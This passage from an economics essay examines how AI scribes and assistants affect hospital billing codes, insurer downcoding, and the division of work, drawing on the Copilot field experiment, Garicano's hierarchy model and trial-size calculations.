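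The transfusion figures are less decisive than they seem. Transfusions in the fast-growing hospitals rose by half, but from a very low level. Doctors treat milder anaemia with iron, so a hospital that starts recording mild cases should see diagnoses rise much faster than transfusions. Sobel (2026) summarised similar data for a Tennessee insurer as "more diagnoses, fewer treatments". Anaemia diagnoses rose from 4.6 to 7.1 percent of maternity patients, while the share of diagnosed patients who got a transfusion fell from 8 to 6.5 percent. Multiplying these rates shows that the share of all maternity patients who got a transfusion for anaemia rose from 0.37 to 0.46 percent.

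Recording a mild case may be accurate but still poor value for the insurer. The more expensive tier exists because sicker patients usually need more care, but a few iron tablets cost very little. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, said in an interview quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate, but some make no difference to the patient's care.

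The strongest evidence of unsupported coding is an audit of one hospital system, where recorded anaemia among maternity patients rose from 2.9 to 23.5 percent in two years. The local Blue Cross company had its own obstetrician check charts, and fewer than 20 percent of the cases met the clinical criteria. But the insurer chose this system because it was an extreme case, and an insurer's auditor has some reason to be strict. The result shows that serious overcoding happens, but we can't apply the 20 percent to other hospitals.

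The evidence that AI caused the rise is much weaker. Wennberg and colleagues did not know which hospitals used AI, and relied on surveys and press releases about adoption and on the timing of the rise, which fits only partly. In the tenth of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest, the share of stays coded as complex rose by 13 percentage points over the three years. More than half of that increase came by the end of 2023, though the paper dates early adopters' significant use of AI to 2024 and 2025. American hospitals had also been moving patients into more expensive tiers for at least a decade, as they did with ordinary electronic records.

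A hospital could see a sudden jump in recorded anaemia without buying any AI if its documentation team began reviewing maternity cases. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* points out that not every hospital's team reviews these cases, and that those that do often add a diagnosis of anaemia. To test the association's explanation, researchers would need the date each hospital switched on its software.

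None of this shows how much scribes contributed, because the estimates also cover software that searches the existing record and proposes codes, which a hospital can use without a scribe. Scribes may matter more in outpatient care. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* estimated possible extra outpatient spending at $1.67 billion or more, compared with $663 million for hospital stays. Those figures cover a different period from the $942 million, so they shouldn't be added to it.

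### Replies from hospitals and billing companies

The Blue Cross companies pay these bills and would like to pay less, while hospitals have the opposite interest. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the accusations unsubstantiated and argues that hospital patients really are sicker. The population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. Changes in coding rules also lead hospitals to report more specific diagnoses.

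These trends probably explain some of the slow rise across all hospitals, though not why anaemia after childbirth tripled within three years in some hospitals but hardly changed in others. The association also cites a 5 percent rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are. But that index is calculated from the same kind of codes that insurers are questioning, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

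The hospitals have stronger evidence when they accuse insurers of doing the same thing. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays insurers more for members with more recorded illnesses. The fact sheet cites an estimate from Congress's Medicare advisers that overcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans in 2025. This suggests that organisations on both sides code more when they are paid for it, though it doesn't show that the hospitals' bills are correct.

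In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026), companies that make billing software say that their tools correct years of under-documentation and that the billing system is at fault. An expert quoted by HFMA (2026), the association of hospital finance managers, likewise attributed the increase to more accurate documentation. The UCSF results fit this explanation, but the maternity audit does not. Luke Chalker, who leads data science at the Blue Cross association, was more cautious than the association's headlines, saying that several factors raise coding intensity and that AI tools are "playing a role".

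### What insurers and hospitals expect

The two sides disagree less in private. Participants at the Peterson Health Technology Institute's January workshop, several of whom had complained of bot wars, also discussed billing. The institute concluded that providers' use of AI was raising billing intensity and medical spending. Caroline Pearson, its director, told Trang that investors, insurers and providers had all accepted that scribes increase coding intensity.

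The providers' agreement is useful evidence because it gives insurers a reason to cut their payments. Insurers at the workshop also reported that coding intensity rose as soon as a provider switched on its tools, which is better evidence of cause than a gradual national trend. But the institute published no figures from those insurers and noted that claims data arrive too late to show the full effect.

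For *Five forces. Few brakes. What 2027 means for healthcare costs*, PwC asked actuaries at 27 American insurers what would push up costs. Nearly 70 percent put AI-assisted documentation and coding among the top three cost pressures for 2027, and about 20 percent, or five or six insurers, put it first. PwC expects the cost of treating people with employer insurance to rise by 9 percent that year.

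AI accounts for only part of that 9 percent, and PwC doesn't say how much. PwC ranked pressures by how far they might push costs above their historical trend, so a small new cost can rank above a large familiar one. Fortune (2026) reports that wages and supplies still account for more of the increase than AI does. The survey also adds little independent evidence that AI raises bills, because PwC's case rests partly on the UCSF and Blue Cross studies. But actuaries help set premiums, so employers and workers may pay for the expected rise before anyone has measured it.

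### Insurers downgrade the claims

Insurers can pay the higher bills, pay for some visits at a lower level (known as downcoding), or cut their rates for everybody. Several have started with downcoding. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically reduced many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. Cigna told Trang that the average difference was $50 a visit.

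A few downgrades can cancel a practice's gain from a scribe. If the scribe adds $1.30 a visit, as at UCSF, one downgrade costs as much as the scribe brings in over 38 visits. At private insurers' prices, it would take fewer visits to make up for a downgrade, but a practice could still easily end up with less money than before.

A practice without a scribe can still lose the $50, even though it never had the gain. It may also have a harder time objecting, because a doctor who did complex work but wrote only three lines about it has little to show the insurer. According to the Peterson Health Technology Institute, the providers without these tools are disproportionately small, rural and independent.

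Cutting everyone's rates has a similar effect. Suppose an insurer pays two practices $100,000 each. One gets a scribe, and its bills rise by 4 percent for the same care. To bring its spending back to $200,000, the insurer cuts all its rates by about 2 percent. The practice with the scribe now gets about $102,000 and the other about $98,000. If the second practice then buys a scribe and the insurer cuts rates again, both are back at $100,000, but each now has a licence to pay for. Daniel Polsky, a health economist at Johns Hopkins University, told Trang that in this case providers would have paid vendors too much for something of little value.

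Downcoding creates paperwork too. The American Hospital Association says insurers often reduce payments without reading the medical record, and reverse many of these decisions on appeal. If so, the time a doctor saves on writing a note may be offset by the time billing staff spend defending it.

Several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn such policies after doctors objected and state regulators looked into them. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI. The bills would protect doctors from wrongful payment cuts but would also make it harder for insurers to resist inflated claims.

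Mehmet Oz, who runs the agency responsible for Medicare, said in September 2026 that AI would raise healthcare costs in the short term because it would "turbocharge" existing billing systems, but he thought the long-term savings would be worth it (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). Medicare already reduces its payments to Medicare Advantage plans to allow for coding intensity, and Dai and colleagues expect those reductions to grow if AI adds more diagnoses.

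A University of Minnesota study due for completion in December 2026 may provide better evidence (McDill, 2026). It uses national Medicare claims to compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted scribes, and separates spending on extra visits from spending on more intensive coding. Claims don't include clinicians' notes, so the researchers would still need audits to tell fair corrections from unsupported coding.

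### Where the note does not set the price

This effect depends on whether the organisation's income is tied to the billing codes, so paying doctors a salary is not enough to prevent it. A hospital that bills for each visit still earns more from a fuller note, even if its doctors are salaried.

Even a fixed payment per patient can depend on recorded diagnoses, as it does in Medicare Advantage. An extra diagnosis can therefore be worth more to the plan than a higher visit level, and doctors benefit only if their contract gives them a share. Dai and colleagues cite Riverside Health in Virginia, where the number of diagnoses per visit that count towards these payments was 14 percent higher with a scribe. At Texas Oncology, the total number of recorded diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. The Riverside figure comes from a scribe vendor's website, and neither figure shows whether the added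 diagnoses were correct.

Dai and colleagues expect a smaller effect in the English NHS, because less money there depends on what doctors record. A clinic with a fully fixed budget would receive no extra money for a longer note. Its spending could still rise if the scribe prompted more tests or referrals, but then patients would be getting more care, whether or not they needed it.

The billing studies here are all American, so a smaller effect in other countries is still a prediction. Researchers could test it by introducing the same scribe in clinics that are paid by code and clinics that are not. If recorded diagnoses rose equally in both, the increase would mostly be a by-product of the software. If they rose only in the clinics paid by code, that would suggest the payment system was the cause.

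Scribes change the system when they raise bills, because the total cost of an episode of care goes up and this affects employers, patients and practices that never bought the software. But Ruth's visit included no extra care, so the higher bill isn't a gain in efficiency. At best, it gave the physician fair payment for work already done. A hospital that reports more wRVUs per doctor after buying a scribe should therefore publish the number of visits and the mix of visit levels separately.

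## Testing whether people coordinate differently

A hospital can save time on notes and letters for years without changing who does what. Economists have models that predict when easier communication should change the division of work, and a hospital or firm can check those predictions. In a large experiment with an AI assistant for office work, people changed how they handled their own email but not how they met with colleagues.

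### How finely to divide the work

Most paediatricians treat every common childhood illness, even in cities with enough patients for a doctor to specialise in a single illness. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, explain this by the effort of coordinating specialists. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several specialists, who would then have to combine their findings.

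In the model, a team of n workers shares all the tasks needed to make a product, so each worker does 1/n of them. Net output per worker is

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

B is output per worker, which rises with the number of specialists, n, because people get better at a narrower job, and with general knowledge, H. C is the cost per worker of coordinating the team, including misunderstandings and conflicts, which also rises with n. Adding specialists raises net output per worker until the extra output from one more equals the extra coordination cost, or B_n = C_n. If a tool lowers the coordination cost of adding a specialist, people should divide the work more finely.

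But saving time on paperwork doesn't always reduce the extra coordination needed to add a specialist. Suppose a scribe saves every doctor eight minutes a day on notes, however many specialists are in the team. C then falls by the same amount for every n, so C_n doesn't change and neither does the best n. The doctors are better off, but they have no reason to divide the work differently. To give them a reason, a tool would have to cut the calls, forms and delays involved in getting a patient like Ruth to a cardiologist and back.

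AI could also make work less specialised. If software helped a family doctor read a heart tracing as well as a cardiologist does, there would be less to gain from sending it to the cardiologist. Becker and Murphy, however, assume that more general knowledge makes specialising more worthwhile. This fits the history of medicine, where probably no more than 15 percent of physicians specialised in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 percent of American physicians by the time Becker and Murphy wrote. We can't tell from their model which effect is larger, so a researcher should look for changes in both directions.

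### Asking an expert or deciding alone

A second model, published by Luis Garicano in 2000, concerns who solves which problems. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, set it out in a compact form. Workers learn to handle common problems and pass the rest to an expert. F(z) is the share of problems that a worker with knowledge z can solve, and h is the time an expert spends on each question, relative to the time a worker has for each problem. One expert can then support

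1/(h × (1 − F(z)))

workers, a number known as the span of control.

The organisation also has to decide how much its workers should learn. In a simplified version of the model, it should keep training them until

a = h × f(z) × m

where a is the cost of teaching a worker one more kind of problem, f(z) is how often that problem comes up, and m is the cost of the expert's time. If questions become cheaper to answer (a lower h), it pays to train workers only for the more common problems, so they ask more often. If knowledge becomes cheaper to acquire (a lower a), workers should learn rarer problems too and decide more for themselves.

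For example, suppose nurses answer patients' messages and pass the hard ones to a doctor (the figures are invented):

| | Messages nurses settle alone | Doctor's time per question, relative to a nurse's time per message | Nurses one doctor can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 0.5 | 10 |
| Questions become cheaper and the clinic trains nurses less | 60% | 0.25 | 10 |
| Knowledge becomes cheaper | 90% | 0.5 | 20 |

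In the second row, the doctor answers each question in half the time but gets twice as many, so the clinic needs as many doctors as before. A manager who looked only at the number of nurses per doctor would miss that the nurses now make fewer decisions.

In this model, only the expert spends time on a question. A tool that just helps the nurse write the question therefore doesn't lower h, the expert's time per question, and may raise it if the question gets longer. In practice, writing takes the nurse time too, so easier writing could still lead to more questions. A tool that tells the nurse the answer should lead to fewer, because it has the same effect as making knowledge easier to acquire. Many AI assistants can do both, so a clinic could count the questions that reach the doctor to see which effect is larger.

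### A test with older software

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) tested the model on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. They also asked how much control production workers had over their tasks and pace, and how many people reported directly to the manager. The researchers matched the answers with a survey company's records of each firm's software.

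Enterprise resource planning systems, which put a firm's data on orders, stock and finance in one place, make information easier to get. Plant managers with such a system had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy than those without one. Intranets make communication easier, and managers with an intranet had about 0.19 standard deviations less autonomy. Both results fit the model. Design and manufacturing software for production workers was also associated with more autonomy for the workers and more people reporting to each manager. Intranets seemed to reduce workers' autonomy too, but this result could be due to chance.

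These are correlations, and firms that trust their managers may buy different software. Bloom and colleagues therefore used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the largest maker of planning systems is based. Firms further away were less likely to have such a system, and the estimated effect on autonomy was larger when the researchers used only the differences in adoption that distance explained. This method works only if distance from Walldorf has no other connection with how firms delegate decisions, which is hard to prove. A single unmeasured cause is still an unlikely explanation, because it would have to produce more autonomy in firms with one kind of software and less in firms with the other.

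The effects are modest. On these estimates, a firm that installed both kinds of software would leave its plant managers with about as much autonomy as before. The results also fit Garicano's model better than the idea that software works by making coordination between units easier. If it worked that way, both kinds should have given plant managers more autonomy, especially in firms with more to coordinate, such as multinationals. Bloom and colleagues found neither pattern.

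The survey questions may be as useful as the results to someone judging an AI tool. Before introducing the tool, and again a year or two later, an organisation could ask its staff what they can decide without permission and how many people report to each manager.

### When somebody has to check the answers

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds to Garicano's model the possibility that a language model can give a wrong answer that looks right, which only someone who knows the subject can recognise. A planning system that looks up a stock figure, by contrast, either gets it right or fails visibly. The paper also distinguishes automation, where AI does a task and a person checks it, from augmentation, where AI extends what a person can do.

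If a firm automates its junior workers' tasks, it should hire fewer but more knowledgeable juniors, because they now check the software's work and any problem they miss would go to an expensive expert. If the tool instead helps juniors do their tasks, the firm can hire juniors who know less. Giving AI to the experts also lowers the knowledge juniors need, because asking for help then costs the firm less.

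In all these cases, the number of juniors per expert first falls and only later rises as the technology improves. Suppose a firm has 100 juniors and 10 experts, and AI takes over the work of 30 juniors. If the remaining 70 still pass as many hard cases to the experts, the firm needs all 10 experts, and the ratio falls from 10 to 7. The ratio rises to 14 only when AI or better-trained juniors reduce the number of hard cases enough that 5 experts can handle them. With augmentation, the ratio instead falls at first because less knowledgeable juniors ask more questions.

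This is a problem for the claim, made by Deloitte among others, that AI lets firms remove layers of management. Xu and colleagues warn that firms that remove them too early will create a bottleneck in checking work and handling exceptions. They cite a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9 to 10 percent within six quarters, while senior employment barely changed. At that rate, a firm with ten juniors per senior would end up with about nine. This fits the early stage of the model, but firms may also cut junior hiring because they expect AI to improve or because business is slow, so a lower ratio alone doesn't show that seniors now spend their time checking AI's work.

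### The Copilot experiment

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, on people doing their ordinary jobs. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 office workers and randomly gave about half of them the tool. Most firms kept to the random assignment for about six months. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, but the team relied on activity logs, whereas most of the British government's evidence on Copilot relies on people's own estimates.

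The average worker with a licence used Copilot in 41 percent of weeks, but the average ranged from 6 percent at one firm to 75 percent at another. A person's firm predicted use better than their industry or how they had worked before. Training or management may therefore have mattered a good deal, but the researchers couldn't observe either.

The main results for everyone given a licence, and for regular users, were:

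| Per worker | Before the trial | Effect of a licence | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, hours a week | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours, hours a week | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Email conversations replied to, per week | 13.6 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Hours from an email's arrival to the reply | 16.4 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Teams meetings, hours a week | 5.2 | no clear change | no clear change |
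| Hours to finish a document written alone | 158 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Hours to finish a document written with others | 288 | −42 | −73 |

Document times are elapsed hours, including nights and weekends. Regular users are people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks after their firm handed out licences.

The estimate of 3.6 hours for regular users is less certain than the average of 1.3 hours. The researchers assumed that a licence changed people's work only by making them regular users, so they divided the average effect by the share of people who became regular users because of the licence, which the figures imply was about 36 percent. If occasional users also saved time, this method would count their savings as regular users' savings. For example, suppose that out of 100 people with licences, 36 regular users saved 3 hours a week each and 55 occasional users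 saved 23 minutes each. The average would still be 1.3 hours, and the method would still give 3.6 hours for regular users instead of 3.

Even the 1.3 hours may not all be saved work. In the logs, email time ran continuously if a person opened another message within 15 minutes. Someone who checked email every ten minutes from nine until noon would be recorded as spending three hours on it. If the same person instead read everything in one half-hour block, the recorded time would fall by two and a half hours, even though much of that time had already been going to other work. Licence holders did group their email more, gaining 1.4 hours a week in email-free blocks of at least half an hour. Fewer interruptions are a benefit, but a firm can't count them as hours of labour saved.

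*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the experiment, instead measured how long people spent reading each message. People with a licence spent 12 minutes less per week on reading, down from about 2.8 hours. The report covered fewer firms and left out time spent writing, so the gap between 12 minutes and 1.3 hours has several possible causes, but the smaller figure is still a reason to be cautious about the larger one.

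Colleagues who emailed licence holders gained little. Licence holders replied to as many conversations as before, and people who wrote to them still waited about 16 hours for an answer. Copilot reduced one coordination cost, the effort of keeping up with information, but did not shorten the wait for others. The earlier report, which timed replies from when the recipient first read the message, found them somewhat faster. In the firms that supplied job titles, however, only staff who weren't managers became faster, which won't help much when a team is waiting for its manager's decision.

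### Why meetings stayed the same

People used Copilot more in meetings than in email or documents, mostly to summarise what others had said. Licence holders spent about five minutes a week more in meetings than the control group, with a 95 percent interval from roughly half a minute less to ten minutes more. This interval rules out any worthwhile average saving in meeting time for people in this situation.

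Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that Copilot made meetings more useful, so people moved other work into them, which cancelled out the time saved. If so, the kinds of meetings people attended should have changed, but they hardly did. Large meetings increased slightly, mostly in the first month, probably because people were being trained to use Copilot.

The researchers prefer the other explanation, that people can change how they read email without consulting anyone but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. Licence holders became slightly more likely to arrive late to meetings or leave early, which they could decide for themselves.

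This is plausible because so few colleagues had Copilot. Firms could buy at most 300 licences each, and for the median worker only 11.9 percent of close colleagues had one. The average worker had seven close colleagues, so about one of them would have had a licence. A team can't replace its weekly meeting with an AI summary if only two of its eight members can get one.

If workers needed their colleagues' agreement to change how they worked, those with more Copilot users around them might have changed more. The researchers split workers at the median on this measure and found that meeting time didn't fall in either group. But even in the upper group, only 37 percent of close colleagues had a licence on average, and many of those rarely used it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about a firm where everyone has the tool.

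Copilot was also new, and AI models have improved greatly since 2024. A better assistant should save more time on email and make fewer mistakes in its summaries. Whether it reduces time spent in meetings still depends on people agreeing to hold fewer of them.

### Documents written together

Documents that people wrote with colleagues took an average of 12 days to finish, and regular Copilot users finished them three days, or about 25 percent, sooner. Documents written alone took as long as before. This goes against the pattern, because we would expect the opposite if Copilot helped only with work that people could change independently.

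Joint documents might benefit because much of the 12 days is probably spent waiting for other people, and Copilot can tell the main author what colleagues have changed and what still needs doing. The saving also looked larger for people with more Copilot users around them, at 54 hours for licence holders above the median and 18 hours for those below it. An effect on the whole team would produce this pattern, but the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

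The 25 percent estimate is also uncertain. For everyone with a licence, the saving was 42 hours, with an interval from about 10 to 73 hours. Before the trial, joint documents took 299 hours in the group that later got Copilot and 276 in the control group. The researchers compared how much each group changed, so if a few slow documents had caused this 23-hour gap by chance, it would have shrunk even without Copilot and made Copilot look more effective than it was.

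For documents written alone, the Copilot group was already 11 hours faster at the start, which would have made the tool look worse. If both starting gaps were due to chance, removing them would leave a saving of about 18 hours on joint documents and 10 hours on solo ones, or 6 to 7 percent in each case. This correction is likely too large, because part of each gap probably reflects lasting differences in what people write. But it shows that the contrast between joint and solo documents may be much smaller than it looks.

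The practical effect also depends on how often people write such documents. The average regular user of Word was the main author of a finished joint document only about once every seven weeks. Finishing a document three days sooner matters a lot if a customer or another department is waiting for it, but hardly at all if it then sits in someone's inbox. Dillon and colleagues couldn't see what happened to the documents afterwards. A firm could check by recording when people made the decisions that depended on them.

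### Programmers who manage less

People who write free software in their own time can change their work more easily than employees. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) studied such developers using a natural experiment in the introduction of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programming. Developers with access to Copilot did more coding and less project management, and worked more alone and less with others. These changes were larger for less able developers. The changes were also strongest in the first year, according to GitHub's *Inside the research*, an interview with two of the researchers.

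Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that AI could flatten hierarchies. If a developer can get an answer from software instead of a colleague, the project needs less coordination, as Garicano's model predicts when knowledge becomes easier to acquire. But a developer may also do less project management because coding has become more enjoyable or more productive, in which case the management work is left undone or falls to somebody else. The researchers could distinguish between these two explanations by checking whether questions and proposed changes wait longer for an answer in projects where the leading developers have Copilot.

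*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* found that Copilot use increased project-level code contributions by 5.9 percent. This is a better measure than one developer's output because it includes the work of people who don't use the tool. But somebody has to review new code before it becomes part of the program. If reviewers can't keep up, a project can receive more code without releasing new versions any faster.

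A volunteer who is tired of managing a project can stop, but a project manager in a firm keeps the job until somebody changes it. The results for volunteers may therefore be better evidence of what people would like to do with AI than of what firms will do.

### Coordination work that moves elsewhere

A tool can seem to remove coordination that still happens out of its users' sight. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) gives the example of Debrief, a tool for financial advisers at Morgan Stanley. Within about forty seconds of a client meeting, the adviser gets a summary, a draft email and an updated customer record. Debrief relies on model risk checks, oversight by a group from several departments, and data systems that have to satisfy regulators.

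Hasan and colleagues argue that the complexity of such work moves to engineers, compliance staff and other specialists rather than disappearing. Their paper is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how much work moves. Total work could still fall a lot, since one oversight group can serve thousands of advisers. If 5,000 advisers each save 10 minutes a day, together they save over 800 hours, which is the working day of about 100 people. An oversight team of 20 would use up only a fifth of that. For a clinic with ten doctors, the same kind of oversight could easily take more time than the tool saves.

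The paper's other example is Klarna, a payments company, which reported that an AI system had handled 2.3 million customer chats in a month, the work of 700 agents. It also reported cutting the time needed for a marketing campaign from six weeks to seven days. Unless writing advertisements took up most of the six weeks, writing them faster could not have saved five weeks, so the company may have removed handoffs and waiting. But these figures are self-reported and have no comparison group. To judge them, we would need to know which steps disappeared and whether the seven days include legal checks and corrections.

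### Randomising the people who share a queue

The Copilot experiment was well designed to measure what a tool does for one worker. To detect a change in how people coordinate, a trial has to give the tool to everyone in a group whose members depend on each other's work, and compare them with a similar group in which nobody has it.

Randomising individual doctors can overstate how much a tool shortens waiting times. Suppose 100 patients wait an average of 90 days for the same cardiology clinic. A researcher randomly gives half of their family doctors a letter drafter, and the faster letters get those doctors' patients into the queue earlier. Those patients now wait 80 days, but the cardiologist still sees the same number of people, so the other patients wait 100. The tool appears to save 20 days, although the average wait is still 90, because it also affected the patients of doctors who don't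 have it. This is called a spillover. To avoid it, the researcher would have to randomise whole cardiology clinics together with all the doctors who refer to them.

Spillovers can also hide a benefit. If doctors with the drafter send clearer letters, the cardiologist may save enough time to see more patients from every practice. Patients in both groups would then wait less, so comparing the groups would show no effect.

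Researchers can measure spillovers by varying the share of people who get the tool. They first assign each site at random to a share, say none, a quarter, half or all of its staff, and then choose at random who gets it within the site. Three comparisons are possible:

- Users and non-users at the same site: what the tool does for the person who has it.
- Non-users at partly equipped sites and staff at sites without the tool: the spillover.
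- Everyone at fully equipped sites and everyone at sites without the tool: the total effect.

This design would directly test why meetings didn't change in the Copilot experiment. If the problem was getting colleagues to agree, meeting time should stay the same at sites where a quarter of the staff have the tool and fall at sites where everyone does. If it doesn't fall even there, the obstacle must be something else. The disadvantage is that the trial needs more sites, because those where only some staff have the tool add little to the comparison between sites where everyone has it and sites where no one does.

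Even if everyone in a team has a licence, the whole team may rarely use the tool in the same week. Copilot users were active in 41 percent of weeks on average. At that rate, a team of eight people acting independently would all use it in the same week less than once in a thousand weeks. The real figure would be higher because colleagues influence each other. Still, a trial of team effects should include training and record who uses the tool. Otherwise, it may only test the effect of having licences.

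### How many clinicians a trial needs

System effects are often small compared with the differences between people, so trials have to be large. Rotenstein and colleagues' study in JAMA found 0.49 extra visits a week per clinician, while the number of weekly visits varied between clinicians with a standard deviation of 18.7. The usual formula for the number of people in each arm is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation/effect)²

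The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. With 18.7 and 0.49, the formula gives about 23,000 clinicians per arm.

Randomising whole clinics raises this further, because clinicians who work together have things in common, such as a busy neighbourhood or a strict manager. Twenty clinicians from one clinic therefore tell us less than twenty from different clinics. The number has to be multiplied by

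1 + (clinic size − 1) × within-clinic correlation

If a trial randomises whole clinics of 20 people, and outcomes within a clinic have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the trial needs nearly twice as many people as one that randomises individuals.

Measuring the same clinicians before and after can greatly reduce the required number. Most of the 18.7 comes from lasting differences between clinicians. For example, one works five days a week in a busy clinic, while another sees patients for half a day and does research. Adjusting for each clinician's earlier visits keeps these differences from obscuring the effect. It multiplies the required number by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between a clinician's visits before and during the trial. The table assumes an r of 0.9.

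| Design | Clinicians per arm |
|---|---|
| Randomise clinicians, measure once | 22,900 |
| Randomise clinics of 20, measure once | 44,600 |
| Randomise clinicians, adjust for earlier visits | 4,300 |
| Randomise clinics of 20, adjust for earlier visits | 8,500 |

The JAMA study shows how much repeated measurement can improve precision. With 1,809 adopters and 6,772 other clinicians, a simple comparison of average weekly visits would have had a margin of error of about one visit in each direction. Following the same clinicians over time reduced this to about a third of a visit. A simple comparison would have needed about nine times as many clinicians to be that precise.

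Measuring over more weeks also helps, because holidays and illness average out and r rises. But it doesn't remove changes that affect a whole clinic, such as a new manager or the closure of a clinic nearby. The last row of the table assumes the within-clinic correlation is still 0.05 after the adjustment. If clinics change a lot for reasons unrelated to the tool, the trial needs more clinics, and adding weeks or clinicians at the same clinics won't make up for it.

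Visits per clinician still measure only part of the system. For waiting times, each cardiology clinic with its referring doctors counts as one unit, however many people work there. Suppose average waits vary between clinics with a standard deviation of 20 days, and a tool shortens them by 5 days. The same formula gives about 250 clinics per arm. If each clinic's earlier wait correlates at 0.8 with its later one, 90 per arm are enough. A trial of that size is too large for one hospital group but possible for a national health service, which already records the dates needed to calculate waits.

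A health service could do this at little extra cost by introducing the tool to sites in a random order, as UW Health did with individual clinicians. The last sites would have to wait more than six months, or the trial would end before anyone could see whether the first sites had reorganised. In the Copilot experiment, people's email habits changed in the first month, but their meetings hadn't changed after six months, and organisations usually take longer than that to rewrite job descriptions.

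## Redesigning the work around the tool

An organisation that wants an AI tool to do more than save a few minutes can add it to existing jobs, move tasks between jobs, or remove a step altogether. Adding the tool requires the fewest people to agree, and removing a step usually requires the most.

| | Add the tool to existing jobs | Move tasks between jobs | Remove the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A doctor drafts referral letters with AI | Software books most patients, and receptionists handle the exceptions | An insurer stops requiring approval for a scan |
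| Main cost | Licences, training and checking drafts | New job descriptions, training, and cover while people learn | Losing whatever protection the step gave |
| Who must agree | The user and whoever pays | Both groups of staff and their managers | Every organisation that relies on the step |
| How failure shows | The user is happier, but nobody else notices a change | Work piles up with the new person or comes back to the old one | Mistakes or spending that the step used to catch |

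Failure is easiest to miss when a hospital adds a tool without changing how work is organised. If doctors like their AI scribe, the hospital may renew the licences for years without checking whether patients wait less. A failed reorganisation, such as moving work to nurses who have no time for it, will probably draw complaints within weeks.

### Point solutions and system solutions

In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, the University of Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb distinguish point solutions from system solutions. A point solution improves one task and leaves the rest alone, while a system solution works only if the organisation rebuilds other tasks around it. Fraud detection is one of their examples of a point solution, because banks that use AI for it catch more fraud but otherwise work much as before. A shop that predicted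 orders well enough to ship goods before customers asked for them would need a system solution, because it would have to redesign its stock, deliveries and returns. Most hospitals use AI scribes as point solutions.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, model an organisation where two people make decisions that have to match. Their example is a retailer, but the model also fits a cardiology clinic where a cardiologist chooses each patient's test and a technician prepares the room beforehand. The clinic's return is

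R = m(αA + γB) + (1 − m)βAB

A is 1 if the cardiologist chooses the right test, and B is 1 if the technician has prepared for it; each is 0 otherwise. The number m measures how independent the two decisions are. If m is 1, the clinic earns α when A is 1 and γ when B is 1. If m is 0, it earns β only when both A and B are 1.

Suppose the standard test is right for 60 percent of patients. Without AI, the cardiologist orders it for everyone, and the technician always has the room ready. With AI, the cardiologist knows the best test for each patient, but the technician keeps preparing the standard one unless somebody sends a message. Let α be 50, γ 30, β 100 and the cost of a message 10. The average return per patient is then:

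| | No AI | AI alone | AI and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions (m = 1) | 60 | 68 | 76 |
| Interdependent decisions (m = 0) | 60 | 60 | 96 |

The interdependent clinic has the most to gain, but a pilot that gave the AI only to the cardiologist would show no benefit, and a manager could reasonably cancel it.

This model assumes that everyone wants the same thing, but in practice better information can also cause disagreement. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of an AI that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients. Doctors can order a stress test for about $4,000, or go straight to catheterisation, which costs about $28,000 but lets them treat a blockage immediately. For a patient with a 15 percent chance of a heart attack, doctors and hospital administrators both prefer to start with the stress test. If the AI puts the chance at 50 percent, the doctors still prefer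 the stress test, but the administrators prefer to go straight to catheterisation. In the economists' illustrative figures, the two sides disagree about any patient whose chance is between roughly 20 and 60 percent.

The administrators could stop offering stress tests, but the doctors would object, and settling the dispute might require new billing procedures or legal protection for doctors. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a hospital may give up the AI to avoid the conflict. That seems too pessimistic for this example, because on the same figures administrators gain only about $700 per patient by skipping the stress test. They could keep offering it and still get most of the benefit.

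Both arguments concern tools that inform decisions, so they apply more to software that sorts messages or referrals than to a scribe, which leaves the doctor's decisions unchanged. This may be partly why scribes spread so quickly.

### What would count against the argument

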